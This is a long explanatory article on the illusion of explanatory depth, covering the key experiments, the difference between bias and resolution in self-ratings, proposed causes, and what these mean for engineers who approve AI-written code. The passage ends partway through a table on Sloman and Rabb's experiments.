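# The Illusion of Explanatory Depth and How Well Engineers Judge Their Own Understanding

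## Understanding a mechanism and believing that one understands it

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how thoroughly one can explain how something works. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices, tried to explain them, and then rated their understanding lower. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues give zippers and speedometers as typical examples in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023). The research is part of the study of metacognition, which is what people know about their own knowledge. It has practical relevance now that engineers approve large amounts of AI-written code.

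An engineer at an online shop is reviewing a component that retries failed card payments, written by a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs code itself). The tests pass. She reads the agent's summary and some of the code, approves the change, and tells a colleague that she understands the component. What would make that claim true?

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, only 25% reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-generated code before running it. Even an engineer who does read every line may not understand the code well enough to see how a customer could end up paying twice.

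### What a thing does and how it does it

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, distinguish understanding based on parts, processes and immediate causes from understanding based on functions, goals and purpose. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, focus on devices and distinguish knowing how to operate one from knowing how its parts interact. Taken together, functional understanding is knowing what a system does and how to use it, and mechanistic understanding is knowing how its parts interact to produce its behaviour.

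A person can have functional understanding alone. The owner of an alarm clock, for example, knows that it is there to wake her. She sets it for seven, expects a noise at seven, and is right nearly every morning. She may not know that the noise comes when a circuit closes between a power source and a buzzer, or what closes the circuit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote, used the same example to point out that a user assumes the clock has a certain design and will work as designed.

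An owner who knows what an alarm clock does can apply that knowledge to a wind-up clock or a phone, even though their mechanisms have little in common. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld count this independence from any one mechanism as a strength of functional explanations. But knowing what the clock does is not enough to explain why its alarm fails to go off.

The engineer at the shop may know that her component retries a failed charge up to five times and then emails the customer, and how to call it from her own code. This is functional understanding, and it supports good predictions as long as the component works as designed. However, her colleagues take her approval as evidence that the component does work as designed.

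Everyday English makes it easy to confuse understanding a device's function with understanding its mechanism. Zemla and Corral note that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. In one of their experiments, 329 undergraduates rated how well they understood how 41 devices work on a seven-point scale. Students who saw photographs of the intact devices gave an average rating of 5.37, while those who saw the same devices opened up or taken apart gave 4.22. The students were assigned to the photographs at random, so the two groups presumably knew about the same amount. The most likely explanation is that seeing the exposed parts changed what the students thought the question was about. Likewise, an engineer who says "I understand it" could be making a true statement about function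 that her listener takes as a statement about mechanism.

There is also no obvious level of detail at which understanding of a mechanism is complete. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that some people know a computer's software, some know its hardware, and most just use it, so one can always ask which aspects a given person understands. Nobody expects the engineer to know how the database arranges bytes on a disk. It is reasonable to expect her to know the mechanism down to the level at which it could fail in ways she would be responsible for, but choosing that level requires a judgment about the job that psychology can't settle.

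### The feeling and the abilities

Ylikoski, a philosopher of science, argues that understanding is an ability. People show that they understand a thing by controlling it, repairing it, predicting what it will do, and explaining it, which includes saying what would have happened under different conditions.

An engineer who understands the payment component can predict whether a customer will pay again if the bank confirms a charge one second after the component has stopped waiting for the reply. If customers complain about double charges, she can find the fault and fix it. She can also add a second payment provider without breaking the protection against double charging, and explain why the component records each attempt before it contacts the bank rather than after.

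A person who can explain a mechanism, predict its behavior or use it well can usually do at least one of the others, but not always. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, retell a story about Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s had to say which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but his explanation was wrong and would have produced wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. Ylikoski also allows for tacit understanding, where someone handles a thing well, or foresees how it will behave, but cannot put the principles into words. A halting explanation therefore suggests shallow understanding but doesn't prove it.

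A fluent explanation of AI-written code deserves at least as much suspicion, because the engineer can repeat the agent's summary. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld mention "inert knowledge", propositions that a person knows without seeing what follows from them, and a memorised summary fits this description well. The engineer can say that the component "prevents duplicate charges" but be unable to say what happens when the reply arrives late.

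The feeling of having understood is separate from all these abilities. Ylikoski calls it the sense of understanding and treats it as a useful but fallible signal. It is useful because fully understanding almost anything would take far too long, so people need some cue for when to stop looking. It is fallible because people sometimes feel that they understand something when they do not, and sometimes understand it without much feeling that they do. In a code review, an engineer uses this feeling to judge when she has read enough. If it comes too early, she stops too early, and a premature feeling may seem no different to her from a well-founded one.

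To measure understanding rather than the feeling of it, researchers use comprehension tests, in which people answer questions about a system, find faults in it or extend it, and their results are scored against the system itself. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants program one small task by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in the finished code by shifting a number by one, reversing a condition, or swapping a plus for a minus, always so that the code still compiled. They measured how many faults the participants found and how long it took. Oertel and colleagues define comprehension relative to the task a developer is trying to do. By that definition, a good score is direct evidence that someone can find faults, but weaker evidence that they can extend a system, for example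 by adding a second payment provider.

### Two ways for a self-rating to be wrong

A self-rating is a person's own score for how well they understand something. Self-ratings can be wrong in level, in order, or both. Suppose three engineers on the shop's payments team predict their scores, out of 100, on a comprehension test of a component, and then take the test. Three engineers on the search team do the same for a component of their own.

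| Team | Expected scores | Actual scores | Expected minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 90, 80, 70 | 60, 50, 40 | +30, +30, +30 |
| Search | 60, 50, 40 | 40, 50, 60 | +20, 0, −20 |

Bias is the mean expected score minus the mean actual score. It measures how far self-ratings are above or below measured understanding on average. The payments team's bias is 80 − 50 = +30 points, and the search team's is 50 − 50 = 0.

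Resolution is how well self-ratings separate those who understand more from those who understand less. A common measure is gamma, which equals (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of people that the ratings put in the right order and D is the number they put in the wrong order. Gamma ranges from −1 to +1, and a value near 0 means that the ratings don't indicate who understands more. Each team has three pairs. The ratings order all three correctly for the payments team, giving a gamma of +1, and all three incorrectly for the search team, giving −1.

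How a manager can use the ratings depends on which fault they have. If she wants to know whom to call when payments break at night, she can find the right person from the payments team's ratings. But if she requires a score of at least 70 to look after a component, all three team members would pass on those ratings, and none of them should. Once she has learned from a test or two that the team's ratings are 30 points too high, she can correct them by subtracting 30. The search team's average would reassure her, but she would then call the person who understands the component least, and subtracting the same number from every rating would not fix that.

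Research on memory makes the same distinction under other names, usually by comparing one person's judgments across many items rather than comparing people. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who correctly believes she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right but is mistaken about which ones. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that people interpreting data often miss this distinction. They add that measured resolution depends on how well people do at the task itself. This matters for anyone designing a comprehension test, because if everyone is guessing, the right answers are due to chance and no self-rating could identify them.

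Resolution is often poor. When people read texts and judge how well they understood each one, the average gamma across studies is about 0.25 to 0.27, according to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*. Leaving ties aside, this means that a reader who rates one text as better understood than another is right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

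Studies of programmers have found both accurate and inaccurate self-assessment. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short AI-written checks on what a function returns and asked whether each check was correct. The programmers judged 74% of the correct checks accurately and only 49% of the incorrect ones, but their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people's ratings of how well they understood code they had produced with AI help agreed with their measured comprehension.

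### Why a rating from 1 to 5 cannot show bias

Engineers are usually asked to rate how well they understand something from 1 to 5, and hardly ever to predict a test score. Suppose the payments team gives ratings of 5, 4 and 3, and scores 60, 50 and 40 as before. The ratings are in the same order as the scores, so the team's resolution is clear. But the ratings don't show whether a 4 is too high for someone who scored 50. Converting the 4 to a percentage gives 80% if we divide it by 5, or 75% if we treat 1 as nothing and 5 as everything. Both conversions assume that the engineer had a percentage of this particular test in mind, and there is no reason to think she did.

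Zawadzka and Higham (2016), in *Recalibration effects in judgments of learning*, call such scales subjective because their points have no fixed meaning, just as a "very small" mammal can be larger than a "very large" insect. Resolution can still be measured on these scales because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Bias is the difference between confidence and performance, which is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. Kaufman and Murali's study is therefore firmer evidence of weak resolution than of the overconfidence in its title, though a rating of "4 out of 5" is hard to reconcile with chance-level performance.

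Researchers sometimes subtract a test score from a self-rating on a different scale, which can badly misclassify people. In the survey for *How labeling of genetically modified foods affects consumers' purchase intentions*, people rated their knowledge of the technology from 1 to 7 and then answered seven true-or-false questions. The researchers subtracted the test score from the rating and classified anyone below −1 as having underestimated themselves. Someone who knows nothing, honestly chooses 1, and guesses every answer has about a three in four chance of getting at least three questions right and being classified this way.

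The remedy is to ask people to predict their results in the units of the test. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* describes a study in which readers' judgments of their understanding and their test scores both ran from 0 to 5, so the difference between them was meaningful. Even this method has limits. Zawadzka and Higham had people rate, from 0 to 100%, how likely they were to remember certain word pairs, and the average rating for the same moderately hard pairs rose when the list also included harder ones. People seem to use even percentages partly to compare the items in front of them, which is a reason to treat a measured bias of a few points with caution, although a bias of 30 points is harder to explain this way.

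### Neighbouring effects

The illusion of explanatory depth is a narrower bias than general overconfidence. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* lists three forms of general overconfidence: overstating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. The illusion concerns explanations in particular. Ylikoski reports that people in Keil's experiments rated their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives quite accurately, and Meyers and colleagues give the world's capital cities as a topic that seems immune to the illusion.

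*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* describes the Dunning-Kruger effect as a pattern in which people with little knowledge or skill in a field overestimate their competence, while those with more tend to judge themselves more accurately. The illusion of explanatory depth is defined by the kind of knowledge people misjudge rather than by how skilled they are, so a highly skilled person could have it about a mechanism she has never had to explain.

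## The experiments that found the illusion

Rozenblit and Keil ran twelve studies for their 2002 paper. In the first six, they looked for the illusion in people's understanding of devices and other mechanisms. In the next four, they compared mechanisms with other kinds of knowledge, and in the last two, they examined the sources of the misplaced confidence. Later researchers have mostly used the procedure from the early studies.

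### A participant's route through the experiment

The first experiment had 16 participants, all Yale students, according to the encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*.

Before rating anything, participants learned to use a seven-point scale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how the researchers taught it with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. For a bicycle, a shallow account might be that pushing the pedals makes it go. A partial account would add that a chain carries the motion to a wheel. A deep account would also explain why the back wheel can keep turning when the rider stops pedalling, and how changing gear trades speed for effort. This training gives people a shared idea of what a 2 or a 6 means, but the ratings are still their own judgments rather than test scores.

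The participant then rated how well she understood 48 items, each beginning with the word "how". The blog post *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)* reproduces the list, which includes zippers, can openers, flush toilets, helicopters and nuclear reactors. A few items are about organs or institutions, such as the liver and the U.S. Supreme Court, and a few are close to an engineer's daily work, such as how an Ethernet network allows computers to share files. At this stage she only had to give each item a number.

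Next she had to write explanations of four of the items, including every step and how each step causes the next, "in one continuous chain from start to finish". She could include diagrams. Wherever she did not know how two steps connected, she had to write "GAP" and carry on.

Suppose one of her four items is how a cylinder lock opens with a key, and she gave herself a 5 for it. She writes that the key slides in, its notches push something up, and the barrel then turns. If she can't explain why pushing something up lets the barrel turn, she writes "GAP". To fill the gap, she would need to explain that the lock contains several spring-loaded pins, each cut in two. Without a key, the pins lie across the boundary between the barrel and its casing, so the barrel can't move. The right key lifts each pin until its cut lines up with the boundary, which frees the barrel.

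After explaining as much as she could in writing, the participant rated her understanding again. The fall from the first rating to the second is the rating drop. Ylikoski notes that the researchers asked participants to re-rate what they had known at the start, so a participant who went from 5 to 3 was correcting her earlier answer. This wording mattered even more after she had read an expert's explanation, because by then she knew more than she had at the start.

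After the second rating, participants answered a diagnostic question, one that only someone who knows the mechanism can answer correctly. For the lock, one could ask why the barrel won't turn when a pin is lifted too high as well as when it isn't lifted high enough. Someone who thinks the key simply pushes the pins out of the way will see no reason why lifting a pin too high should matter. A written explanation lets people dwell on the parts they know and pass quickly over the rest, which a diagnostic question prevents.

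She rated her initial knowledge again after answering the diagnostic question, and once more after reading a short but thorough explanation by an expert. Each rating drew on a different kind of evidence. After writing her own explanation, she could compare it only with her idea of what a complete one would contain. The diagnostic question pointed her to something that experts consider central, and the expert's text showed her a complete explanation.

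Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped strongly after each re-rating, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, which other researchers calculated from the second and third studies. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.49 means that about 69% of first ratings lie above the average later one, compared with 50% if there were no drop. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the average drop would be about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. This is a moderate effect, and the two sets of ratings overlap a good deal.

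The procedure also includes a question with a right answer, but the illusion is usually measured only by the change between two of a person's self-ratings. People can lower a rating for reasons other than realizing they understand less than they thought, which limits what the first six studies can establish by themselves.

### Facts, procedures and stories

If people are simply overconfident, the drop in ratings should appear whatever the subject. Rozenblit and Keil tested this in Studies 7 to 10 by comparing mechanisms with facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as baking and making an international phone call, and the plots of movies.

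In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) reported that the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and narratives.

General overconfidence would have inflated the first ratings for all four kinds of knowledge, so it cannot be the whole cause of the drop for mechanisms. People who write out the steps of a recipe also produce an answer and rate themselves again, yet their ratings stay about the same. The drop for zippers therefore can't be explained just by the tiredness of writing a long answer or by people becoming modest when asked the same thing twice. It must come from something about explaining a zipper that is absent when describing a recipe.

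However, the four kinds of knowledge differ in many ways besides whether they involve a mechanism. A person who can't name a country's capital usually finds out as soon as she tries, perhaps while choosing her first rating. Most people have cooked a meal far more often than they have explained a lock. The comparison therefore shows that confidence about mechanisms is unusually likely to fall, but it doesn't show which feature of mechanisms is responsible.

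Later research supports Rozenblit and Keil's finding about procedures better than their finding about movie plots. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports six preregistered experiments, meaning that the plans were recorded before the data were collected. In one, participants showed the illusion for the plots of familiar movies, contrary to the 2002 result. In another, participants showed no illusion for common procedures, as Rozenblit and Keil had found.

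People judge their knowledge of procedures accurately, which is enough to counter the idea that they overestimate all their knowledge. The result for movies weakens the stronger claim that the illusion occurs only with mechanisms. That result may be less surprising given that a plot is also a chain of causes. Someone who enjoyed a thriller may find, halfway through retelling it, that she doesn't know why a character went back to the house. Shiffrin and colleagues describe the illusion as larger for explanations than for recalling a movie or making an international call, which is the safer wording on the present evidence.

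In a 2004 paper on how people become aware of the limits of their understanding, Mills and Keil reported that children have the illusion too. Young children lack the special reasons that students at a selective university might have to think well of their own knowledge, such as years of good marks. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, cite the findings on children and those of 2002 as evidence that the illusion is distinct from general overconfidence. They also list subjects other than devices for which researchers have reported the illusion, including mental disorders, climate protection and government policy.

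### Parts in plain view

The 48 items did not all produce the same drop. In Studies 11 and 12, Rozenblit and Keil asked what makes people confident at the start and what makes them overconfident. They concluded that the illusion is most robust for things with visible mechanisms, such as can openers and zippers, which people can work out an explanation for while looking at them. People overestimate their understanding less for devices like computers, whose important parts are nearly all hidden. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake being able to see how a thing works for knowing how it works.

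This is compatible with the experiment by Zemla and Corral, whose students gave lower ratings when they saw devices opened up or taken apart, because the two findings concern different quantities. Rozenblit and Keil's is about how far ratings are too high, while Zemla and Corral's is about the ratings themselves. A person rating a zipper from memory can picture the parts and feel that she could easily explain how it works. When she looks at a photograph of the inside of a device that is normally closed, she sees dozens of parts for the first time and is reminded that the question is about them.

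The finding about visible parts comes from comparing different devices, and those with visible parts also tend to be simpler, older and more familiar, so it is hard to be sure that visibility itself causes the overconfidence. If it does, the finding should concern anyone who reviews software, because being able to inspect every line of a program's source code makes it easy to feel that one could explain it whenever necessary. However, Rozenblit and Keil studied household devices, not code.

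### Bicycles drawn from memory

When people lower their self-ratings, they have changed their minds about what they knew, but a researcher has to test them to find out what they actually knew. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson (2006) tested people's understanding of bicycles, which have large visible parts and which nearly everyone has used. Even among participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle.

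Participants first rated how well they understood how bicycles work, from 1 (little or no knowledge) to 7 (thorough knowledge). Lawson told them they didn't have to be experts to choose 7. They then added the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain to an unfinished sketch of a bicycle. Next, they chose the usual position of the frame, the pedals and the chain, each from a set of four pictures. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

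Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair a real bicycle. Some people drew a frame bar joining the front wheel to the back wheel, which would make steering impossible. Others put the pedals where they could not drive the chain. The most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars. In the first group, 36% drew the chain wrongly.

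| Group | People | Made a drawing error | Made a picture-choice error | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% | – | – |

Poor drawing can't explain these results, because people made almost as many errors when they only had to pick a picture. Misunderstanding the task can't explain them either. Lawson told the second group that she did not care about wobbly lines and wanted them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers, yet they did worse than the first group. She attributes most of the difference to the larger share of women in the second group, since among non-experts women made about three times as many errors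 as men.

This difference between the sexes also complicates the comparison between expert cyclists and non-experts. Lawson recruited her experts from cycling and caving clubs and from the annual meeting of a cycling campaign, and 88% of them cycled at least once a week. Most were men, while the first group of non-experts was more evenly mixed, which could explain part of the experts' advantage. But the experts also did better when men and women were compared separately. Among men, 22% of non-experts and none of the experts made drawing errors. Among women, 65% of non-experts and 28% of experts did, though the last figure comes from only 18 women. These error rates don't show whether trained people are also better at judging what they know.

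The group with a real bicycle in front of them did about as well as the experts. The other non-experts lacked information they could have picked up by looking at any bicycle in the street, and they had not memorized it despite years of seeing and riding bicycles. This fits Rozenblit and Keil's suggestion about visible parts. People who have always been able to look at a bicycle have never needed to remember how its parts fit together, and may not notice that they don't remember until they have no bicycle to look at.

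In both of the first two groups in Lawson's study, people who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors. The correlations between first ratings and errors were −0.43 and −0.36, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring these figures shows that first ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in errors in one group and 13% in the other, so the ratings had some resolution, though not much. Their bias is impossible to calculate because the ratings and the error counts are on different scales.

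More surprisingly, the ratings fell by only 0.1 points in the first group and 0.2 in the second, and neither fall was statistically significant. Yet 44% of the first group and 60% of the second had just drawn a bicycle that would not work properly. One participant did remark afterwards, "I thought I knew more about the workings than I actually did". If Lawson had measured only the rating drop, she might have concluded that people understand bicycles about as well as they think.

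The likely reason is that people notice their mistakes less easily when drawing than when explaining. Someone who draws the chain around both wheels can finish without noticing her mistake unless she imagines turning the handlebars. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to state how each step causes the next and mark where they could not. People are more likely to notice missing knowledge when explaining step by step than to notice a false belief when drawing. The size of a rating drop therefore depends both on how many errors people make and on whether the task makes them notice those errors.

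The experts' ratings instead rose by 0.2 points, a small but statistically significant change. Rating oneself a second time therefore does not automatically lower the rating. People may raise their rating after doing well at a task and lower it after struggling.

### Outside judges and the effect of power

Körner and colleagues tested whether people who feel powerful are more prone to the illusion. Their three preregistered studies, with 607 participants in total, combined self-ratings with outside judgments. Earlier research had linked power to overconfident decisions, such as betting on one's ability to answer extremely difficult questions that one hasn't yet seen. It had also linked power to abstract thinking, which some psychologists regard as a cause of the illusion.

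The first of the three studies had 163 participants, nearly all university students. The researchers asked half of them to imagine living in a large apartment and choosing a new flatmate from several applicants, to make them feel powerful. The other half imagined that they urgently needed a room and had applied for one in an unattractive apartment. Everyone then rated their understanding of 19 items, wrote explanations of three of them, and rated those three again. The items were devices for some participants and procedures for others.

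Five trained judges, who did not know the participants, read the explanations and rated the understanding they showed on the same seven-point scale. Körner and colleagues could then measure both the usual drop from a person's first rating to her second and the gap between her first rating and the judges' rating of her explanation. The gap comes closer to a measure of bias, but the judges could rate only what was on the page, and a person may understand more than she writes down.

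Across the studies, Körner and colleagues found the illusion for devices. Their result is valuable mainly because they committed to a plan in advance and tested far more people than the 16 in the original experiment. A striking result from so few people can easily be an accident.

Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on their illusions about devices. A weak manipulation is unlikely to be the reason, because in a pilot study with 57 people, those who imagined choosing a flatmate reported feeling much more powerful than those who imagined needing a room (averages of 4.80 and 3.54, Cohen's *d* = 1.25). That effect size is more than twice that of the rating drop in Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies.

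In the second and third studies, Körner and colleagues also examined narcissism, a trait marked by grandiosity and an exaggerated view of one's own abilities. They expected power to strengthen the illusion most in narcissistic people, and found a small combined effect of power and narcissism.

The three studies give only indirect evidence on whether managers overrate their understanding more than the people who report to them. Imagining a choice of flatmates for a few minutes is different from running a department for ten years, and a manager also has fewer occasions to handle the details herself. The third study came a little closer to working life because it dropped the imagined scenario and measured how powerful people generally feel, using an established questionnaire. But people can feel powerful without holding a position of power, and none of the studies compared people who approve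 work with the people who do it.

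## Why people overrate their understanding

Researchers have proposed many causes for the illusion but have not agreed on one. Meyers and colleagues list several without choosing among them, and they may not need to choose, since a person can overrate her understanding of a lock for more than one reason. But the evidence is much better for some causes than for others, and not all of them apply to an engineer reading AI-written code. Zemla and Corral discuss the proposal that people rate how well they know what a device does when the researcher is asking how it works. This is mainly a concern about what the ratings measure. The other proposals are possible explanations for why people who understand the question still rate themselves too highly.

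### Four causes proposed in 2002

Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people overrate their understanding partly because they mistake parts they can see for parts they remember. The bicycle drawings in Lawson's study fit this, but they show how little people remember, not whether they overrate what they remember.

An engineer can open the code whenever she likes, so it matters little if she remembers it badly. The greater risk is what the code doesn't show. For example, she can read the line that records a payment attempt and the line that contacts the bank, but no single line shows that a double charge may depend on two copies of the component running at the same time.

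Mechanisms also come in layers, and Rozenblit and Keil thought that people mistake understanding one layer for understanding the layer below it. Gaviria and Corredor give the example of someone who knows which natural disasters are linked to climate change and assumes that she knows how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. Gaviria and Corredor object that this can't be the only cause, because people overrate their understanding of some mechanisms more than others. Nearly every mechanism has a layer below the one people know, so the layers alone don't explain the difference.

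The idea applies well to software because programmers build it in layers and name the pieces. Suppose the payment component calls a function named "charge_once". The engineer sees the name and feels that she knows how the component avoids double charges, but she has learned only what the function is for. Whether it works depends on the code inside it and, below that, on how the payment provider handles a repeated request.

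The next proposed cause is that explanations have no clear end. People know when they have finished naming a capital city or baking a cake, but an explanation of a lock could stop at the key, the pins or the springs. This makes it hard for people to estimate in advance how much they could explain. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, participants explained devices in the usual way and then rated how complete and accurate their explanations were. The researchers concluded that people's sense of an explanation's completeness helps to correct their overestimates of what they know.

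That conclusion is weaker support than it may seem. Someone who has just decided that her explanation had many gaps will probably give herself a low second rating, so the two answers may be nearly the same judgment. Film plots are also a difficulty, because a plot has an obvious end, yet an experiment in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* found the illusion for plots too.

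Programming does have one clear stopping point, when the tests pass. Passing tests are evidence of what the component does in the cases tested. An engineer who stops reading then may understand well what the component does and still be unable to explain how it works.

Rozenblit and Keil's remaining proposal is that people seldom explain how things work, so they seldom find out that they can't. Zeveney and Marsh (2016) tested part of this idea in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*. They asked 100 people to rate how well they understood eight mental disorders, including depression and schizophrenia. Half then tried to explain each disorder, while the other half listed as many of its characteristics as they could. The average rating on the seven-point scale fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained, but showed a negligible change, from 2.97 to 3.02, among those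 who listed characteristics.

Recalling facts about a thing therefore gives people little warning that they can't explain it. A person could talk about the symptoms of depression for years without noticing that she doesn't know how one symptom leads to another. But the experiment shows only that trying to explain something can lower people's ratings of their understanding, not that the ratings were too high because people hadn't tried.

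A better test would compare people with more and less practice in explaining, and Gaviria and Corredor's 2024 experiment comes close. They asked Colombian students to rate their understanding of events in their country's recent history before and after explaining them. Ratings fell by about half a point less among students who had taken university courses on the subject than among those who hadn't. The students who had taken courses had presumably read and written more historical explanations. But they had also chosen to take the courses and probably knew more history, so practice in explaining may not be the reason.

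The results of three preregistered experiments by Meyers and colleagues are harder to fit with this account. People who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained, such as how snow forms. Failing to explain a zipper is not evidence about how well someone understands snow, so at least part of the drop must come from something broader than feedback about a particular mechanism.

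Code reviewers may lack practice at explaining code, since they can approve a change without explaining it to anyone. Engineers do get feedback that people who use zippers rarely get, because their systems fail and they have to find out why. An engineer who hands every bug report back to the coding agent gets less of this feedback.

### Abstract thinking, social pressure and mental load

In 2010, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla proposed that people overrate their understanding when they think abstractly. For example, a person can think of locking a door as securing the house, or as turning a key until a bolt slides across. Someone who thinks only about securing the house isn't thinking about the details of how the lock works, so she won't notice that she doesn't know some of them. Alter and colleagues reported a series of studies in which the illusion was larger when people thought abstractly.

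Körner and colleagues found little support for this. In their third study, with 242 people, a measure of abstract thinking was practically unrelated to the rating drop, with a correlation of no more than 0.04 in either direction. They also re-examined the six most important *p*-values that Alter and colleagues had reported. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. When an effect is real, most of the significant *p*-values should lie well below the usual limit of 0.05. The six values were spread more evenly than expected, even if each study had only a one in three chance of detecting a real effect. Six values are not many, but together with the near-zero correlation they leave the claim with little support.

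Recent replications also cast doubt on construal-level theory, from which Alter and colleagues started. The theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them, such as events far in the future. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. The effect of distance in time was Cohen's *d* of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and the effect of distance in space was 0.04, compared with 0.55. In the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the SIPS psychology conference, 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate with samples two and a half times the original size.

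Those replications tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. Abstract thinking could still inflate self-ratings when something other than distance causes it. But there is currently no good evidence that an engineer would judge her understanding of a component better if she first started thinking concretely.

People may also overrate what they feel they ought to know. In 2021, Gaviria and Corredor reported larger rating drops for topics that people considered more socially desirable to understand, even after controlling for familiarity. For example, it is more socially desirable to know how inflation works than how the stock market works, and people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more.

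The experiment on Colombian history was partly an attempt to repeat that finding. The 255 students rated their understanding of eight events, explained one of them, and rated that one again. Their ratings fell by about one point on average, but the drop was no larger for the events that Gaviria and Corredor had chosen as more desirable to know about. The two sets of events also differed less in desirability than the researchers had intended, with a *d* of 0.39, compared with 0.97 among similar students in the earlier study. The failure to repeat the 2021 result therefore weakens it but does not overturn it.

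If social desirability does affect how people rate their understanding, it should do so at work. An engineer on the payments team is supposed to know how payments work, and "I don't really understand this" is uncomfortable to write in a review, so she might give herself a higher rating than she believes. The problem would then be a lack of candour, and asking her to explain the code to herself in private wouldn't solve it.

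Gaviria and Corredor also tested whether people overrate themselves more when their minds are busy. Some students had to remember a pattern of four boxes and two nonsense syllables while giving their first ratings, with only four seconds for each rating. The others remembered an easier pattern and had no time limit. The busier students' ratings later fell about a third of a point more, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

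In an unplanned analysis, the researchers compared individual students. Those who did worse on the memory tasks had larger rating drops, with correlations of −0.23 in the less busy group and −0.26 in the busier one. But the memory score also included attention checks. Careless students could have done badly on both parts and given careless first ratings, so the correlations don't establish that a full memory caused the larger drops. Students who did better on three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers had smaller drops, as earlier research had found. Perhaps people who habitually check their first thoughts do so when rating their understanding too.

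An engineer who reviews code between meetings, with two other changes still on her mind, is like the busier students in this experiment. The result makes it reasonable for her team to check whether uninterrupted reviews produce more accurate self-ratings, though it gives them little reason to expect a large effect.

### Counting other people's knowledge as one's own

Everyone depends on knowledge that others hold, and some psychologists think the illusion arises partly because people lose track of which knowledge is their own. In 2014, Kominsky and Keil found signs of this when they studied word meanings. People overestimated how many differences they could name between similar words, and the overestimates were related to how many more differences they thought an expert could name.

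If people borrow their confidence from experts, they should have less of it in fields where the experts themselves understand little. Zeveney and Marsh chose mental disorders as such a field. In a pilot study, 50 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "we fully understand" various topics. The average was 5.73 for devices and 3.72 for mental disorders. In the main experiment, 50 people rated their understanding of devices, such as a zipper, and explained how they work, while 49 others did the same for disorders, such as how the symptoms of depression develop. Both groups showed the illusion, but the ratings for devices fell further, because they started higher and ended at about the same level as those for disorders.

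We would expect this result if people borrow knowledge, but it could also arise because ratings that start low have less room to fall. The difference may also be unstable. When Zeveney and Marsh tested disorders again in the experiment on listing characteristics, the ratings of people who explained fell by 0.67 points, more than the average drop of 0.56 for devices and disorders together in the first experiment.

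People who thought that society understood a topic well also rated their own understanding higher. The correlation was about 0.3 before they explained the topic and 0.4 afterwards. If people mistake society's knowledge for their own and explaining corrects the mistake, the correlation should have weakened. Some people may choose high numbers for every question. Zeveney and Marsh also point out that they asked about society's understanding only at the end, when trying to explain could already have changed people's answers.

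Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports four online experiments in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested borrowed knowledge more directly. They made up scientific phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, and described them briefly without explaining them. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, while others read that scientists did not. Everyone then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Because the phenomena were invented, the differences in ratings cannot reflect real knowledge of them.

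| Experiment | People | Scientists understand it | They understand it but must keep it secret | They don't understand it |
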